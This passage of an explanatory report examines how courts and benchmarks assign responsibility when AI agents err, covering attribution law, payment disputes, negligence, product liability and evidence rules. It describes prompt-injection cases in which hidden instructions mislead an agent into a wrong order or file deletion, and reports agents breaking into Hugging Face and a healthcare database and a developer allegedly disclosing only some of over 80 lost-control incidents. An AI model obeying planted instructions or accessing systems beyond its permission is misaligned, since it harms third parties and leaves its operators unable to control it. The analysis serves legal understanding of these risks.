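| Claude Opus 5, asked directly by Zheng and colleagues | 51% | 36% |

Opus 5 also named the right agent in 67% of short runs and 82% of long ones. These comparisons are rough because Wang and colleagues gave their system the correct answer to the original task, and Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. At that size, one long run changes the result by 3.6 percentage points.

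Jin and colleagues report a much higher figure, 91%, on a newer test, Who&When Pro. But they trained the program on other examples from the same test, which includes errors that researchers planted. Random guessing also finds the right step 26% of the time on that test, compared with 6% on the long runs of Who&When. The result suggests that a company could train a useful tool on its own agents' past failures, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool would work on an unfamiliar agent at another company.

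Some of the errors may come from the logs rather than the models, since Who&When contains only the agents' outputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, point out that a poor score alone doesn't establish whether the record or the method is at fault. In their test on the short runs, the best method found the decisive step 45% of the time. Chen and colleagues improved results on their fuller records from 30% to 33% by also letting the AI investigator rerun the system with changes. Such reruns are possible only while someone still has the same software and model.

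A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, while the model found it in at most 14% when asked in any of three ways. An investigator could use this method only with access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer.

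These tools can help an investigator decide where to look first, but Wang and colleagues say they should assist human analysis, not replace it. A dispute between companies would probably be harder to analyze than the tests, because each test provides a single log of the whole run, while Alder and Birch each have only part of the log.

People can also disagree about which agent is at fault when the facts are clear. Suppose Alder's search agent mistakes a price for ten bolts for the price of one, and a checking agent fails to notice that the resulting order is ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task, here the search agent's. Chen and colleagues blame the checking agent if its job was to catch such errors, because the order could still have been corrected until the check. Alder and Birch would have to choose between these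 rules before they could use software to identify the agent at fault.

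## What must be proved to hold someone liable?

Suppose every record survives and shows that Alder's agent ordered 50,000 bolts from Birch. Alder refuses to pay for 45,000 of them. A court then has to decide whose act the order was, whether Alder authorized it, and who bears the loss.

The party that places an order may not be the one that authorized it or the one that must pay for it. If a thief orders bolts with Alder's token, the order is the thief's act and nobody at Alder authorized it. Alder may still have to pay if its contract with Birch makes it responsible for its tokens. If a hidden instruction misleads Alder's own agent, the order is probably Alder's act, but Alder can argue that it never authorized the quantity. The loss then falls on Alder or Birch unless someone finds the author of the instruction.

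A signature is mainly evidence about the act, while a token's permissions or a signed mandate are evidence about authority. Even with both kinds of evidence, who bears the loss depends on contracts and statutes, many of them older than AI agents.

### How sure the court must be

In a US civil case, the party making a claim usually must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. English courts use much the same test. Many courts in continental Europe require more, at least in principle, because the judge must be convinced of the fact. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and courts generally refuse to express that standard as a percentage.

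In the earlier example of a disputed order, an unfamiliar address and a late hour raised the chance of theft to about 96%. A civil court that accepted those figures would find that a thief sent the order, and Alder wouldn't need to name the thief. But a prosecutor would have to prove who the thief was and what they intended, and Birch's log contains little about either.

Most hacking crimes also require proof that someone acted knowingly or intentionally. An agent can't stand trial, and its operator may not have known what the agent was doing. The operator could therefore owe money for an intrusion even if prosecutors couldn't prove it was a crime.

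Courts are wary of general statistics even in civil cases. If thieves send one in ten disputed orders and Birch's only evidence is a valid token, there is a 90% chance that Alder sent this order. If that were enough for Birch to win, it would win every such case, including those in which a thief placed the order. In 1945 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a driver's claim against a bus company. The driver's main evidence was that no other company was licensed to run buses on that street. Birch should bring evidence about this order as well as about orders in general.

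### Whose act was the order?

In most of the United States, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 9, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect*, makes an electronic record attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Birch can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works.

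This rule requires no particular credential, and none is conclusive. Birch could rely on a key-bound token, an email from Mara or a receipt for the bolts. A bearer token would be weaker evidence.

In Arizona's version, *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* expressly adds acts of "the person's electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a person's review. In other states, the Act's official comments lead to the same result. In one example, a company's computer orders goods when its stock data meets certain parameters, and the order is the company's own. Alder likewise chose its AI agent and put it to work, so a court would probably attribute the order to Alder, even though the agent is less predictable than that computer and Alder could argue that 50,000 bolts fell outside any parameters it had set.

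Section 9 does not state who must prove attribution, but under ordinary principles the party relying on it must, here Birch. A Maryland statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution* makes this explicit, but it applies to software and other computer information and wouldn't cover bolts.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), has no force until a country enacts it. It defines automated systems broadly enough to include programs whose output varies, and so AI agents. Under Article 7, a system's actions are attributed according to any procedure the parties to a contract have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

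Alder and Birch could agree, for example, that any order with a valid WIMSE signature over its contents is Alder's. Without an agreement, Birch would have to show that Alder was using the agent to buy bolts. A thief who ran a different program with Alder's token would be the user of that program, so the second rule would not attribute the order to Alder. That rule is harder to apply if Cedar operates the agent for Alder, because both companies use it in some sense.

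In a draft guide to the law, UNCITRAL acknowledges that tracing an AI system's output to a particular party's will may be difficult. Article 7 largely avoids this difficulty because a court has to establish who used the system, not who wanted the result.

### When Birch should have noticed

Attributing the order to Alder doesn't always make Alder pay for it. Under Article 8 of the Model Law, Birch can't rely on an action if Alder could not reasonably have expected it and Birch knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that Alder did not expect it.

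Birch's own sales records could be the best evidence. If Alder has bought 5,000 bolts a month for two years, Birch should probably question an order for 50,000. If Alder's orders have ranged from 2,000 to 60,000, Birch has no reason to suspect a mistake. The second condition is harder to apply when Birch's software accepts the order in half a second without anyone seeing it. A court would have to decide what a supplier should build its software to detect.

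US law reaches similar results through older rules on mistake. A buyer can sometimes escape a contract if the seller had reason to know of the buyer's error. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act adds a rule for companies that have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose Alder and Birch agree that each side's software will confirm any order above 10,000 bolts. If Alder's software follows the procedure, Birch's doesn't, and a confirmation would have caught the extra zero, Alder can avoid the effect of the mistaken order. Alder would rely on the agreement and the missing confirmation, and wouldn't have to explain why the model wrote 50,000.

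### Real and apparent authority

Alder might concede that its agent sent the order but argue that the agent exceeded its authority. When the agent is a person, that argument often fails because of apparent authority. A company has to honor a deal that its representative had no permission to make if something the company said or did led the other side to reasonably believe the representative had permission.

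Suppose Alder registers its agent with Birch and states a limit of $50,000 per order. Alder later lowers the limit to $2,000 in its own settings but doesn't tell Birch. The agent then orders bolts for $20,000. By analogy with a human buyer, Alder would have to pay, and the decisive record would be what Alder told Birch, not its internal setting. If the agent's token had contained the $2,000 limit, Birch could hardly have believed that the agent was allowed to spend $20,000.

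The comparison isn't exact, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the subject that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the program has no authority of its own to exceed, and its order is Alder's. Apparent authority fits better when Cedar operates the software, because Cedar is a company that Alder might have presented as its buyer. Courts have rarely had to decide whether issuing a token with a broad scope amounts to telling the recipient that every order within that scope is authorized.

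Apparent authority helps Birch less if a thief used Alder's token. Birch's belief that the order was authorized has to come from Alder's conduct, and Alder did not tell Birch to trust whoever copied the token. Birch might still argue that Alder can't deny the order if Alder had published the token by mistake, knew about it and sent no warning. The date Alder discovered the leak then matters as much as the order itself.

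Alder can also approve an order afterwards. If it learns that the agent bought 50,000 bolts and then uses them all in its factory, it will have trouble arguing that nobody authorized the purchase. Stock records could prove that Alder used the bolts, without any evidence about the agent.

A contract could settle many of these disputes in advance, for example by making Alder responsible for every order placed with a valid credential until it reports the credential stolen. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are preparing standard terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). Regular trading partners have good reason to agree on such terms. A shop that sells to an unknown agent will have to rely on whatever terms appear at checkout.

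### Disputed payments

Payment law deals with the relationship between Alder and its bank. Whether the bank may charge Alder's account is a separate dispute from whether Alder owes Birch for the bolts.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form. If the payer denies consenting, the payment provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and that no technical fault affected it. But under Article 72, a record that someone used a payment instrument does not by itself necessarily prove that the payer authorized the payment, or that the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A provider that alleges either fraud or gross negligence must supply supporting evidence.

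As with a bearer token, the record looks the same whether the owner or a thief made the payment. An unfamiliar device or a message from Alder confirming the purchase would help show who made it.

Businesses can get less protection than consumers, because Article 61 lets a provider and a business customer agree not to apply Article 72. Alder should therefore check its bank's terms before giving an agent access to an account.

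The EU is replacing the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the evidence rule, in Article 55. The version that Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on in November 2025 would also require refunds for consumers when a fraudster poses as their payment provider. That requirement would not cover a shop that poses as Birch. The regulation will apply only after a transition period, so the directive still governs payments for now.

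US law is much less favorable to business customers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers most business bank transfers, Alder and its bank can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves it followed the procedure in good faith, the transfer generally counts as Alder's even if a thief ordered it. Alder can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief neither got in through its staff or systems nor used information from a source it controlled. If the thief copied a key from Alder's debugging log, Alder would bear the loss.

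The €4,900 payment to the look-alike shop is harder to classify. Mara signed a mandate with a €5,000 limit, and the agent's key signed the final purchase. A provider would argue that she consented in the form they had agreed. Mara could reply that she agreed to a limit but not to this payee. The provider has the better argument if the terms she accepted allowed the agent to choose the payee, but courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to purchases that an agent completes.

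### Careless operators

Birch and Alder have a contract, but an agent can also harm a company its operator has never dealt with. The injured company would usually have to prove negligence. That means showing that the operator owed it a duty of care, that the operator was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of loss.

Suppose a hidden instruction makes Alder's agent delete files at a company where the agent had only come to read prices. The company argues that Alder should have given the agent read-only access. US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, times its size, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is careless if

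*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose read-only access costs Alder $300 a year, and without it the agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $40,000 of damage. The expected harm is $800 a year, so Alder should have paid the $300. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected harm would be $200 a year, and skipping the precaution would be reasonable.

The main dispute would probably be over *P*. Public warnings about prompt injection, such as the one in AP2's documentation, would help the injured company, but Alder's incident reports and test results would be more specific evidence. If those tests had shown the agent following hidden instructions in 5% of trials, Alder could hardly argue that the risk was remote.

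The company must also prove that the carelessness caused its loss. It has to show that its files would have survived if the agent had only had permission to read. That is easy here, because such an agent couldn't have deleted them. It would be much harder if the alleged mistake were a vague system prompt, since nobody can be sure how the model would have responded to a better one. Running the model repeatedly with both prompts could provide evidence, if someone has kept the page and the model version.

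An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. US courts have not established an equivalent rule for AI agents. One argument for such a rule is that operators profit from their agents and can control them. An argument against it is that an operator may have taken every reasonable precaution, and ignoring those precautions would give it less reason to take more. Without such a rule, the injured company has to prove that Alder's people were at fault.

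Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, without injury or property damage. Deleted files might count as property damage, but a ruined sales campaign might not.

### Defective agents

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

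Only natural persons can claim under it, so neither Alder nor Birch can. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction of data that isn't used for work. Mara couldn't recover the €4,900 her assistant spent at a look-alike shop, because that loss is purely financial.

Suppose instead that her assistant from Fir reads a hostile email and deletes her family photographs. Mara probably can't see Fir's logs or understand how the assistant works. The directive helps her in two ways.

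First, a court can order Fir to disclose relevant evidence if Mara presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, within limits that protect trade secrets. Second, the court must presume that the assistant was defective if Fir fails to disclose that evidence, if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, Mara needs to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the court presumes the rest. Fir can rebut any of these presumptions.

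The duty to disclose gives Fir a reason to keep good logs, since they may be its only way to rebut a presumption. But the duty covers only evidence at Fir's disposal, so courts will have to decide how to treat a company that deleted its logs on schedule a week before the claim arrived.

Fir can't reduce its liability merely because a stranger wrote the hostile email, if a defect in the assistant also contributed to the harm. Fir could argue that no developer can fully prevent prompt injection, but the directive's defense covers only defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not reveal at the time, and developers already know about prompt injection. Fir's better argument is that the assistant was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

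The directive doesn't create negligence claims. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on those in 2025, so each country's law still governs them.

In the United States, plaintiffs are testing whether older product liability rules apply to AI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), in February the court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. Its rulings may settle whether a chatbot counts as a product, but they won't directly decide who is liable for an agent's purchase or break-in.

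### "The AI did it on its own"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They can't argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The law could apply to Alder as the agent's user, to Cedar if it modified the agent, and to the model's developer, so they can't all avoid paying by blaming the software. But none of them is automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the claim, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. Alder can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm but not that the agent acted by itself, and a court may struggle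 to separate the two arguments.

The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it became law, an injured company might need to prove which model an agent had used, which neither a workload certificate nor a signed web request establishes. The developer would probably have the best records of its model's use, but also the most reason to withhold them, since they could help establish its liability.

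### Getting a log into evidence

A US federal court has to admit a log before a jury can consider it. Birch must show that the log is relevant and that it is authentic, meaning that it is what Birch claims it is. For authenticity, Birch needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log authentic. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produced the record, so an engineer may not have to testify. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for a copy that someone has verified, usually with a hash.

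Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, stresses that this certificate covers authenticity, not reliability. Even if Birch certified that its server wrote "50,000", Alder could still try to show that the server was faulty.

The hearsay rule can also keep a record out of evidence. It limits the use of statements that people made outside court to prove that what they said is true. A line that Birch's server generates automatically is usually not hearsay, because no person made the statement. An email in which Mara later writes that she asked for only 5,000 bolts is hearsay if Alder offers it to prove what she asked for. Her original instruction is not hearsay, because a command doesn't assert a fact.

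An agent's explanation of its own conduct fits neither category well. Suppose the agent tells Mara, "I ordered 50,000 because Birch's page recommended it." A program wrote this, but it reads like a witness's account and could be false. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the rules have a gap here, because none squarely stops an ordinary witness from repeating an AI system's conclusion in court (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). He would treat such statements as hearsay, so courts would admit some and exclude others.

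Furman's committee tried a different approach, treating AI output like expert testimony. In August 2025 it published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which covers "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commentators saw no problem that needed a rule yet, while others thought the problem was already urgent, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

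The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 to cover only the products of artificial intelligence. Under the revised text, the party offering the evidence must show that the evidence rests on sufficient data and that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Showing this would ordinarily take an expert. Under the draft note, courts should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the result.

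Rule 707 probably wouldn't affect Birch's ordinary order log, which contains no expert opinion. It could affect an AI-generated report on which agent caused the error. Current models fail to identify the decisive step in most long runs, so a party relying on such a report alone would probably fail to prove it reliable.

The committee didn't send the revised rule out for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving toward shelving the project.

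Alder might also claim that Birch faked its log with AI. Furman's committee has drafted a rule for this but is holding it in reserve. Under it, Alder would first have to present evidence of fabrication, not just an accusation. Birch would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Courts have rarely needed such a rule so far. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with deepfakes.

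### Signatures and seals in the EU

EU law gives some electronic signatures more weight than others. Under the eIDAS Regulation, a court can't reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. A qualified signature, which requires a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device to hold the signing key, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

Only a natural person can create an electronic signature in this legal sense. A company uses an electronic seal, which may suit an agent better because software can apply it without a person present. If Alder attaches a qualified seal to an order, the court presumes that the order came from Alder and that nobody has changed it since. To overturn that presumption, Alder would have to produce evidence, for example that a thief used the sealing key. A qualified timestamp creates a similar presumption about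 the date.

The signatures that agents make with SPIFFE, WIMSE or Web Bot Auth keys are not normally qualified seals. A court can still accept them as evidence, but Birch has to explain how they work and show that the key was Alder's. For large orders, a qualified seal might be worth the cost because it shifts much of that work to Alder. But the seal doesn't show that anyone at Alder approved the quantity, and a misled agent with access to it would create a presumption against its operator.

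### Three orders in court

Under these rules, the burden of proof differs for an ordinary order, an order placed by a thief and an order caused by prompt injection. The table covers cases where no contract between the parties changes the rules.

| Dispute | Who must prove what | Most useful records | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order for 5,000 bolts that Alder doesn't pay for | Birch proves that the order was Alder's and that it delivered the bolts | Birch's order log and the delivery receipt | Alder pays |
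| Order with a stolen credential, for which Birch bills Alder | Birch proves that the order was Alder's act, and Alder offers evidence of theft | Alder's and the cloud host's logs, and the date of Alder's warning | Birch bears the loss if the evidence of theft is good |
| EU payment with a stolen credential, which Alder disputes | The payment provider proves authentication and correct recording, and needs more to prove authorization | The authentication log, the device used and any confirmation from Alder | The provider refunds most or all of the payment unless Alder was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
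| Order for 50,000 bolts after prompt injection, for which Birch bills Alder | Birch proves that Alder's agent sent the order, and Alder proves that Birch should have noticed the mistake | Birch's order log and Alder's past orders | Alder pays unless the mistake was obvious |
| The same order, for which Alder sues the agent's maker | Alder proves carelessness or a broken promise, causation and a loss that the law compensates | The saved page, the model version and repeated runs | Uncertain |

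Birch can win the fourth dispute without knowing what the agent read before making its mistake, because Alder chose to let the agent place orders. The cause of the mistake becomes decisive only when Alder tries to recover its loss from somebody else.

### Lawsuits over the July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the lawsuits that followed concern what OpenAI knew, what precautions it took and what it told the public, rather than who operated the agents.

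Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The nonprofit seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

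LASST must first show that it can sue, since the agents didn't enter its systems. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but LASST still has to prove that the expense was real and that the hack caused it.

LASST's claim relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a system or causes someone else to access it. OpenAI discovered the link only after the intrusion had ended. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but removing that defense still leaves LASST to prove knowledge. LASST could argue that OpenAI knew its agents were attacking systems outside the test, because staff had found them scanning its research network in June. Courts have not settled whether that knowledge is enough.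 The appeals court's reading of "access" in Amazon's case against Perplexity offers limited guidance, because a customer was directing Perplexity's assistant.

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. LASST and the law firm from the September case are among their lawyers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July intrusion and lists later discoveries, such as an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. Attribution is harder here than in the LASST suit because the plaintiffs have to connect each of the five companies with its own incidents or practices.

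California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November. His office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. Public nuisance claims usually concern harm to the community as a whole.

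The state has had access to evidence that an ordinary victim would struggle to obtain. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Proving those numbers would support the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public, even if nobody can establish which agent caused each incident.

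According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it may also help the state, because OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every lab has identified.

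The state wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties could total at most $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each customer who relied on a misleading safety statement, a million such customers would raise the maximum to $5 billion.
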